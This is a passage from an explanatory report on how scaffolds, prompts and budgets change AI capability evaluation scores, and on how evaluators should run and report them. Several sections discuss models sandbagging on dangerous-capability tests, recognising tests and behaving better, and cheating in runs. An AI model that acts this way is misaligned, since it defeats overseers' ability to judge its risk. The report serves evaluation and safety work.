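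Strands Agents, which develops an open-source toolkit for building agents, later claimed a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, against an official score of 30.16% (*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*). The two scores aren't comparable. Strands Agents tested 25 games, the size of the public set, while official scores come from semi-private games. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort, because it had little time (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

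The Strands scaffold stores the current screen and the game's history in files. Opus 5 could search those files and run its own code, and it wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The developers call this the same minimal scaffold their customers use, but it also borrows from PRO-LONG, a scaffold an early testing partner of ARC Prize had already used on these games.

Opus 5 wrote the scripts itself, so the scaffold doesn't seem to have supplied the solutions. But Strands Agents doesn't report a score on held-out games, a comparison at equal budget, or results on other tasks. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, scaffolds that Opus 5 designed for itself averaged about 40 points on held-out games. The model can probably do much better than 30% on unfamiliar games with good tools, but the 99.95% score doesn't show how much better.

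ARC Prize treats results with PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code. That is reasonable for comparing models with people, but in a safety evaluation the combined performance is usually what matters, since people who misuse a model can run code too.

### A checking loop for the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems that require full proofs, each worth seven marks. Days after the 2025 contest, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported that a publicly available model could solve five of them with the right scaffold. The model plays every role in the scaffold:

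1. **Solve:** the model writes several solutions. The prompt demands rigour and tells it to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. **Improve:** the model reviews each solution and continues working on it.
3. **Check:** with a different prompt, the model goes through the proof line by line and lists its problems. It labels each one a critical error or a gap in the justification.
4. **Check the checker:** the model reviews that list and removes mistaken complaints.
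5. **Correct:** the model revises the proof, which then goes back to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject:** the scaffold accepts a proof that passes the check five times. It rejects one that keeps having serious problems.

The loop gives the model more tokens to finish its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and Huang and Yang found that it nearly always ran out while writing its first solution. Step 2 gives it another 32,768 tokens, and each later call adds more. In Merrill and Sabharwal's terms, the scaffold adds serial computation.

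As a baseline, Huang and Yang cite results from MathArena, which tests models on new competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 answers to a problem and selected the best one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% this way, Grok-4 scored 21.4% and GPT-5 scored 38.1%. With the loop, all three solved the same five problems and scored about 85.7%, or 36 of the 42 marks, which suggests one mark for partial progress on Problem 6. The paper prints the proofs in full, and they are the main evidence for the five solutions.

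### What hints the prompts supplied

The standard prompts for solving and checking contain no mathematics relevant to these problems. In the first experiments, however, Huang and Yang added a sentence to two of the problems, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry, which turns a diagram into equations, for Problem 2.

They argued that these are general methods that any thorough search would try, so the hints mainly saved computation. If a model would otherwise try eight standard methods in turn, naming the right one could save up to seven failed searches. But someone has to know which method to name, and a user who can't solve the problem might not know.

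Huang and Yang later removed both hints, changed nothing else and got solutions to both problems, though this took more compute. The final version of the paper includes solutions that all three models produced without hints. This is good evidence that the hints weren't necessary, although Huang and Yang don't report how many attempts failed. Hints and larger token budgets could partly replace each other as ways to close the elicitation gap.

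### The loop on other problems

The best evidence for the loop comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. It was held after Huang and Yang had published their code, so the problems were new, and they were not from the IMO. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 94.5%, enough to place third among 434 contestants. Without the loop, the model scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

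*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller gain. Human experts graded Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the loop on 30 difficult problems. IMO medallists had written 18 of them for the benchmark. The table converts the published percentages into marks.

| Source of the problems | Marks available | Model alone | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
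| New problems | 126 | 20 | 22 |
| Reworded from IMO 2024 | 42 | 3 | 8 |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 42 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 210 | 37 | 52 |

Only two of the 15 extra marks came from new problems. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting, since published problems and their solutions may have been in the model's training data. Overfitting can't explain the result on the university competition, whose problems were also new. Perhaps the loop helps most when the model's first attempt is nearly right, and much less when the model has no useful idea. Luong and colleagues worked on Google DeepMind's Olympiad system, which did far better on these problems, so they weren't entirely neutral judges of a rival method.

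The checker is also less reliable than Huang and Yang thought. They had observed that it seldom missed critical errors, but they hadn't measured this. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that on 28 of the 30 difficult problems, the checker gave a solution full marks five times, and most of those solutions were completely wrong. One solution that passed in their own run stated that it was incomplete. The checker's prompt asks for errors in the steps, so a partial proof can pass if the steps it includes are correct.

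Huang and Yang's original comparison is also weak because it didn't give both methods equal computation. Dang and colleagues estimate that the loop costs roughly $300 per problem and note that a hard problem can take thousands of model calls. Selecting the best of 32 answers takes far fewer.

Dang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with their own scaffold. It picks out unproven claims from promising proofs, then asks the model to prove each claim, and also its opposite, in a fresh session without the original proof. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full scaffold scored 55% on the difficult problems. An ordinary loop of solving and checking scored 34.3%, with a budget of about 2.1 million tokens for every problem, as many as the full scaffold needed on its hardest one. Both scores come from an automatic grader and only 30 problems, but a gap of about 20 points is good evidence that the design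 itself helped.

Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently had more mathematical ability than a single call revealed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* takes a similar view of Google Deep Think's gold-medal score, because models already available to the public could solve some of the same problems. But the table shows that the loop couldn't make up for missing ideas on most of the new problems.

By the 2026 contest, the strongest model didn't need a special scaffold. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares the AutoFyn scaffold with each developer's own coding agent. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems with either one. With the AutoFyn scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.0 marks higher out of 42, and GLM 5.2 scored 11.3 marks higher, 32.0 instead of 20.7. The scaffolds differed in tools, running time and the use of several agents, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gains. No weaker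 model solved Problem 3 with either scaffold, in 18 attempts.

### Project Naptime

An older case from computer security shows how a test without tools can mislead. In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark with tests in which a model reads a small program and has to find an input that makes the program fail. In one group of tests, the failure is a buffer overflow, where a program writes more data than the space it has set aside can hold. The best model scored 0.05 out of 1 on those tests and 0.24 on a group with more complicated memory errors. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

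Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand, of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the tests gave models too little help. In *Project Naptime* (2024), they let a model reason at length and gave it the tools a human researcher would use. It could look up parts of the code, run Python to calculate exact inputs, and use a debugger to see how the program handled them. It could also pursue different ideas in separate attempts, and software checked whether an input caused the failure.

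The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the other, harder tests. The project's headline figure, an improvement of up to 20 times, comes from the buffer overflows, while the improvement on the harder tests was about threefold. These ratios depend heavily on the starting score, and a baseline of 0.10 would have halved the headline figure. The absolute gains of 95 and 52 percentage points are more informative, and both are very large.

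None of the tools contains a solution. They seem to have removed an obstacle, because both people and models find it hard to predict exactly how a program will handle a long input without running it. But the comparison does not meet the equal-computation test, because the original models answered directly, while Naptime's could reason, run code and try again.

There is also some evidence that these gains transfer to real software. In November 2024, Google reported that Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, had found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program.

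The exact scores are now mainly of historical interest, because agents routinely have such tools and models are far stronger. On newer security benchmarks, the programmer Simon Willison lists GPT-6 Astra at 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Its progress over GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. Willison lists Sol at 78.5% on ExploitBench, while TNW reports that OpenAI changed a published figure for Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%. Evaluators can't use numbers like these to estimate an elicitation gap, or even a difference between models, without knowing how each test was run.

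### The attempts that nobody publishes

A team that builds a scaffold and gains 30 points is more likely to publish than a team that gains nothing. Published gains are therefore larger than the gains people typically get, even if every report is honest.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 200 teams each try a new scaffold. The true gains average 1 point, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each team's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The true gains and the errors are both normally distributed. Teams publish only measured gains above 10 points.

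| Group | Average gain |
|---|---|
| True gain, all 200 teams | 1.0 |
| Measured gain, the 16 or so teams that publish | 12.9 |
| True gain, the same 16 or so teams | 5.6 |

If the published teams retested their scaffolds on fresh tasks, their average gain would fall from 12.9 points to 5.6. Retesting would correct for luck in the measurements, but it would still leave out the 184 teams whose scaffolds did less well. The average gain across all the teams is only 1 point, so 5.6 points is too much to expect from the next new scaffold.

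Failures appear when researchers commit to reporting all their results. Lehmann and Vahdati published the results of all 27 scaffolds that their models built for ARC-AGI-3, and 12 of them scored lower after two revisions. Competitions can reveal failures too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a prize-winning entry that got its best score with all of its extra components turned off. Its author also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly.

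Companies may also look harder for faults in a test when their model does badly. OpenAI examined the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold because Sol's score was surprisingly low. The faults it found were real, but a scaffold that inflated a model's score might never get the same scrutiny. TNW quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. The same article also gives a less suspicious explanation, which is that model versions, scaffolds and grading often change in the last hours before a launch.

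Choosing the best run made little difference for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, because all six scores with the adapter were between 96.7% and 99.9%. Readers can see this only because ARC Prize published the scores for every effort level it ran.

Selective publication can also hide large gains. A company may keep its best scaffold secret for commercial reasons, and a criminal has no reason to publish one. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to both the average gain and the largest gain anyone has achieved.

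Astra's results on the semi-private games show what the model can do with the Provider Adapter, regardless of how many other scaffolds failed. But an evaluator can't use the three cases to estimate how likely a new scaffold is to help another model on another task, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

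## How capability evaluations should be run and read

Evaluators usually have to judge whether a model is dangerous before anyone knows whether a much better prompt or scaffold for it exists. A success puts a lower bound on the model's ability, but evaluators need further argument before they can treat a failure as an upper bound.

### How much a failed attempt is worth

Failures are still evidence, and repeated failures can add up. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for tests of harmful outputs that works equally well for abilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the model has the ability, and *q*₀ the chance if it doesn't. After *n* independent attempts that all fail, evaluators should multiply the odds that the model has the ability by

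((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))^*n*

Improving the prompt can be far more informative than repeating the test. Suppose evaluators initially think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and a model without it never succeeds. If a capable model succeeds in 1% of attempts with a poor prompt, fifty failures multiply the odds by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, which leaves a 38% chance that the model has the ability. If a better prompt raises a capable model's success rate to 20%, ten failures reduce that chance from 50% to about 10%.

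The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If a bug in the scaffold cuts off the instructions every time, fifty failures are no stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than one failure.

Nobody knows *q*₁ for a new model, but evaluators can test their procedure on a model known to have the ability. METR's guidelines recommend running the whole procedure on a reference model, and suggest trying a password-locked model as well. If the procedure misses the ability there, its failure to find an ability in a new model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Passing this check gives only limited reassurance, because the new model may need a different prompt.

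### From failures to a claim of safety

Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps.

1. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) a model inserts into company code each month.
2. It builds test tasks that resemble the harmful work or contain easier parts of it.
3. It tries to get performance on those tasks at least as good as the model could show in real use.
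4. It uses the results to estimate the worst harm likely in real use.

Failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of safety, because a model that can't do one necessary part of a job can't do the whole job by itself. But a person using the model might do the missing part, so evaluators also have to consider what help the model would have.

Prompts and scaffolds matter most in the third step, where Redwood Research distinguishes two aims. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get the model to do, for example by building a scaffold or retraining it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do when inputs in real use trigger dangerous behaviour that the tests didn't. The main worry is a model that sandbags during its evaluation and performs at full strength afterwards.

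### Bounding what people could do

For the human bound, evaluators compare the labour and skill of a team of testers with those of the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors are more numerous and probably more skilled, and when someone publishes a better scaffold, both groups can use it.

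This argument works well for small groups but poorly for large ones, because no company can hire a team that matches the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep working on a popular model for years. A test team may also have only weeks when an attacker has months. Evaluators can therefore defend only claims about specific kinds of people over a stated period, such as lone attackers in the next six months.

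### Bounding what unusual inputs could trigger

The second bound is harder to establish because the testers have to show that the model isn't holding back, whereas for the first they were competing with other people.

Developers often start with a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. According to Redwood Research, developers who rely on prompting this model would have to list the reasons it might underperform, show that helpful-only training removes most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. That training would probably expose and remove a general reluctance to do harm, but it might miss sandbagging that is limited to a few important tests.

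A developer can also train the model on one group of dangerous tasks and test it on another. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test group, training on the first group may not stop the sandbagging. The developer would see a low score and could wrongly conclude that the model can't collude.

A model that sandbags on only a few tasks will have an odd pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which testers may notice. If it sandbags on many tasks, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behaviour. Redwood Research also argued that models at the time were barely capable of the reasoning that targeted sandbagging needs. That argument is weaker now that models have deliberately underperformed in controlled experiments without being told to.

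Searching for better prompts and scaffolds therefore helps much more with the human bound than with the second bound. If a model might be holding back, evaluators also need to fine-tune it, because fine-tuning recovered some locked abilities that prompts had missed.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

A common scaffold makes scores comparable, costs less to maintain, and prevents a company from gaining an advantage by spending more on its scaffold. But it can suit one model and handicap another, as PI did with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

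The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the purpose is to find out what each model can do.

The case for tuning the setup is stronger for a release decision, because attackers won't restrict themselves to a common scaffold. METR recommends using whichever version of the model and scaffold performs best, or explaining why the chosen ones should perform best. This doesn't require a new scaffold for every model, since one good general scaffold in *Harness-Bench* did nearly as well on average as choosing a scaffold separately for each model. A reasonable minimum is to run a good common scaffold and at least one alternative,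 then read the failed attempts. Evaluators can publish scores from both the common scaffold and the tuned setup, as ARC Prize does.

Evaluators can also use the developer's own scaffold, but it isn't always better than theirs. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold and less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. The two results came from slightly different sets of tasks and the Codex result was preliminary, but an evaluator who had tried only Codex would probably have badly underestimated the model.

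### When to stop trying

Google DeepMind sees no clear point at which to stop eliciting capabilities. Further work might always reveal more, but evaluators have deadlines. METR (2024) designed an example protocol that a small team could complete on a budget of a few million dollars. That is cheap compared with training a leading model, but more than many outside evaluators can spend.

METR's guidelines base the stopping rule on why the model fails. Evaluators sort the failures on their development tasks into three kinds:

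- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on almost any task. The model refuses, for instance, or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as a mistake about a difficult technical concept.
- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may make more mistakes.

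Evaluators should fix every spurious failure. They can stop once they have also dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. An outside reviewer can then read the records of the final test and check whether each remaining failure falls into a permitted category.

The rule has the advantage that other people can check it, but a better scaffold may later fix a failure it classes as "real". In 2024, METR counted the difficulty of fitting a long task's essential information into the model's context as a real failure. By 2026, context compaction was an ordinary setting, and it was one of the two changes that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it hadn't yet tested in a full evaluation.

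Evaluators can also check whether extra effort still raises the score, but if success stops rising with more tokens, the model may just be stuck on an obstacle that a different tool would remove. METR suggests having a second team try to improve the result afterwards, which would test the evaluators' judgement. If the second team easily adds 20 points, for example, the first team stopped too early.

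### Does hard elicitation exaggerate the risk?

Most people will never write a custom scaffold, use tens of millions of tokens on one task or retrain a model. One could therefore object that a score from a team of specialists overstates the risk from ordinary users. If a company restricts a model because of that score, many people lose a useful tool even though they could never have obtained the dangerous result. METR recognised this problem and tried to keep its example protocol from being overly conservative.

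Safety evaluations are mainly about the few people who want to do serious harm, and those people will try harder than the average user. Expertise also spreads, since anyone can run a good scaffold once it is public. Some improvements need little money or skill, such as those that raised an agent's success on security exercises for less than $36.

This reply justifies only as much effort as plausible attackers would make. A company also can't tell from a single score, obtained with the most extreme setup, whether it should worry about all its users or only about well-funded groups. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes using elicitation to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Evaluators could report a score for each kind of attacker, starting with someone using an ordinary chatbot.

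Another reason high benchmark scores can overstate real risk is that agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings, as METR has found. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A benchmark score from thorough elicitation may therefore be a reasonable upper estimate of what the same setup would achieve in practice.

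Uplift studies measure the effect on people more directly, by comparing what they can do with an AI system and what they can do without it, for example with only an internet search. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, opened draft guidance on evaluating uplift for public comment in November. Uplift studies can under-elicit too, because participants who are new to a model may use it badly at first.

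### Separate tasks for development and testing

Evaluators generally agree that some tasks should be held out, but how many is less clear. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets: two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators shouldn't look at the last set until they finish tuning.

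These proportions are risky for small benchmarks. With 100 tasks, a 25% share leaves only 25 for the final score. If the model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error is ten percentage points, so the model could easily score 40% or 60%. The network notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages. For expensive agent tasks, tuning on fewer tasks and keeping more for the test would often be better.

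METR's guidelines are less strict about looking at the test set. Evaluators may fix a spurious failure that appears there and run the task again, or even count the run as a success. This is reasonable because a failure caused by a tool crash doesn't measure the model's ability, and in a safety evaluation it is usually worse to miss an ability than to overestimate one.

Rerunning only failed tasks to correct for suspected faults raises the score even if the faults had no effect, because lucky successes are never retested. If a model solves each task half the time, rerunning ten failed tasks will add about five successes on average. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR had looked for faults only in failed runs and called the procedure highly biased. The best solution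 is to publish the score before and after such corrections.

A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators fitted the scaffold to the development tasks. If the score falls after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats this as a sign that someone may be deliberately making the model look weaker.

### Leaving room for later improvements

Prompts and scaffolds keep improving after a model's release. Evaluators can allow for this with a safety margin, treating the model as dangerous before its measured score reaches the danger threshold. The size of the margin should depend on how fast these methods improve and how much time remains until the next evaluation.

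METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows one way to calculate a margin. METR examined whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside human control. It started from the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and projected OpenAI's past rate of progress forward. At the 97.5th percentile of these projections, the horizon reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger.

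The projected figure is about five times the measured one. This margin is larger than better scaffolds alone would require because it also allows for new models. But the calculation assumes that progress continues roughly as before, and METR warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could make it wrong.

A margin can be smaller when a model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can repeat the evaluation as scaffolds improve and restrict access if necessary. Redwood Research recommends this kind of regular retesting, as long as the software stays secure. Once people can download the weights, the developer can't take them back, so the first evaluation has to allow for every improvement that might come later.

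The margin should also depend on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's capabilities. If they used only a plain prompt, the margin has to cover methods that attackers already have as well as future ones. If they gave the model a bigger budget and better tools than any likely attacker has, the score already includes part of the margin, and adding a full margin would count that part twice.

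### What an evaluation report should contain

Readers can judge a score only if they know how hard the evaluators tried to raise it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires at least a list of the elicitation methods used in each evaluation. For agents, it also calls for the scaffold or an account of how the evaluators developed it, and a general description of the tools and the environment. A phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" is not very informative by itself because it doesn't specify the data or methods.

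The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. Readers need this record because they should interpret the best result from 50 prompts differently from the best result from two. They can also use it to see what didn't work. The same failure with five different scaffolds is better evidence that a model lacks an ability than one failure with one scaffold.

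Evaluators should also report how many runs hit the token limit. METR recommends reading every run that scored below the maximum and writing down why the model failed. The evaluators should then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. This declaration is useful because others can later prove it wrong.

Companies may have good reason to keep some details private, since a report on how to get the best performance on a dangerous task could help someone carry it out. They can give those details to regulators or trusted evaluators and publish the general method, the budget and the number of configurations they tried, which reveal little about how to misuse the model.

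### A release decision that depends on the setup

In this invented example, a company will add strict safeguards if a model can solve at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The company has 200 held-out tasks and a separate set for development.

| Setup and method of scoring | Score | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold, 2 million tokens per task | 36% | Yes |
| Best of five scaffolds, 2 million tokens | 41% | Yes |
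| Best of five scaffolds, 20 million tokens | 46% | Yes |
| The same, after rerunning tasks where a tool crashed | 49% | Yes |
| The same, with a safety margin of 8 points | 57% | No |
| Best of five scaffolds, 20 million tokens, scored on development tasks | 54% | No |

The first evaluation would put the model well below the threshold. Better elicitation raises the score by 13 points, but it stays below the threshold, so the company could still announce that the model passed. This would be misleading even without a safety margin, because the standard error with 200 tasks is about 3.5 points, and a true success rate of up to about 55% would be consistent with the result.

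The last row leads to the same decision as the safety margin, but for a bad reason. The company chose the scaffold because it did well on the development tasks, so the 54% is probably too high.

The company could defend releasing the model without strict safeguards if it had good evidence that no likely attacker would use 20 million tokens per task. Readers could then examine that claim about attackers separately from the score. If the company published only the first row, readers could not see that the decision depended on the token budget.

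### Current guidance

UK AISI has standardised how its teams run elicitation experiments in areas such as cybersecurity and criminal misuse. Its checklist covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test data separate and fixing serious failures. The institute also expects researchers to share negative results internally, so that colleagues avoid repeating failed ideas and get a less one-sided picture than published successes give. UK AISI regards its norms for the more intuitive parts of the work, such as writing good prompts, as still developing. This seems right, since advice about prompts quickly goes out of date.

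METR's guidelines are more specific about what to do after a failure, and its later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows the advice in practice. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, although the gains beyond 5 million were modest. It also tried two other scaffolds and looked for signs of sandbagging in the model's reasoning. Finally, it found that counting runs in which the model had cheated as successes would have raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes without changing the conclusion.

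In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced voluntary draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The guidance covers language models and agents. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on it and gives outside evaluators more detail on elicitation. But it leaves agent evaluations, where scaffolds matter most, mostly to other documents.

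The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the government finalised it in August but had not published it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how much elicitation it specifies.

### What European rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the clearest legal commitments on elicitation. This part of the code applies to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that could pose risks on a very large scale. Companies that sign it promise to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model. Its examples include fine-tuning the model and changing the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget.

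The code sets two minimum standards for this work:

- The company must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
- It must match the way people are expected to use the model, including similar scaffolds and tools.

The first standard is close to Redwood Research's human bound. Under the second, a company that plans to sell a model inside a coding agent can't rely on tests of the model alone. Both standards are sensible, but the company still has to make the hardest judgements, about who the likely attackers are and what they can do. The code calls for adequate computing budgets but doesn't give a figure.

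The code also lets companies do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A company could easily get this comparison wrong if it tuned the scaffold for the old model and reused it for the new one. The code requires good elicitation for these benchmarks too, and a safety margin wide enough to cover missing information and measurement errors, but again it doesn't say how wide.

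Signing the EU's Code of Practice is optional. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission planned to start enforcing the relevant rules on August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### What the companies do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all built safety frameworks around capability evaluations, but their public accounts differ in what they reveal about elicitation.

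The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic gave the model five attempts and counted a success if any of them succeeded. Reporting these choices helps readers compare results, but counting any of five attempts is fair only if an attacker could tell which answer is right.

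OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to drastically improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance. This assurance is more useful than a list of methods because it covers techniques that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about. Google DeepMind has explained its reasoning in the most detail, in the paper by Shah and colleagues, but readers can't tell from it how much effort went into any particular score.

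A framework can also promise thorough elicitation without showing that the planned methods are enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for elicitation because its framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools but didn't link them to what attackers might do or give evidence that they were sufficient.

### What access outside evaluators get

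Outside evaluators can check a company's claims only if they can try things the company didn't. With an ordinary customer account, they may get refusals, which hide abilities that someone could reach by getting around the safeguards. They may also be unable to fine-tune the model or see its full reasoning.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* says that, where appropriate, evaluation teams should get access to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with past test results and enough time. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For comparison, the team looking for sandbaggers in AISI's auditing game had the equivalent of one person working 20 eight-hour days.

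Companies that sign the code must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Actual access has often been much worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. They also criticise the code because it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The code's list partly answers this criticism, but a company still decides which items are appropriate.

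Developers worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or make it easier to steal a model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy too. A developer that sees the held-out tasks could train on them, which would make the next evaluation worthless. The code therefore forbids companies from storing or analysing the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

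Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outsiders now need to be able to examine a model's internal workings (white-box access), because the model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. The case for this access is strongest for the second of Redwood Research's two bounds. An evaluator who only wants to know what users could do with better scaffolds can learn a great deal without it, as long as refusals don't interfere.

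Even a well-informed evaluator may depend on the developer's word. METR based its conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assurances, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not verified them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed both facts, so readers can take them into account.

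Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that by September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. How useful that access is for elicitation will depend on whether evaluators can run their own scaffolds with large budgets on a model without safeguards, and publish the result if their score is higher than the company's.
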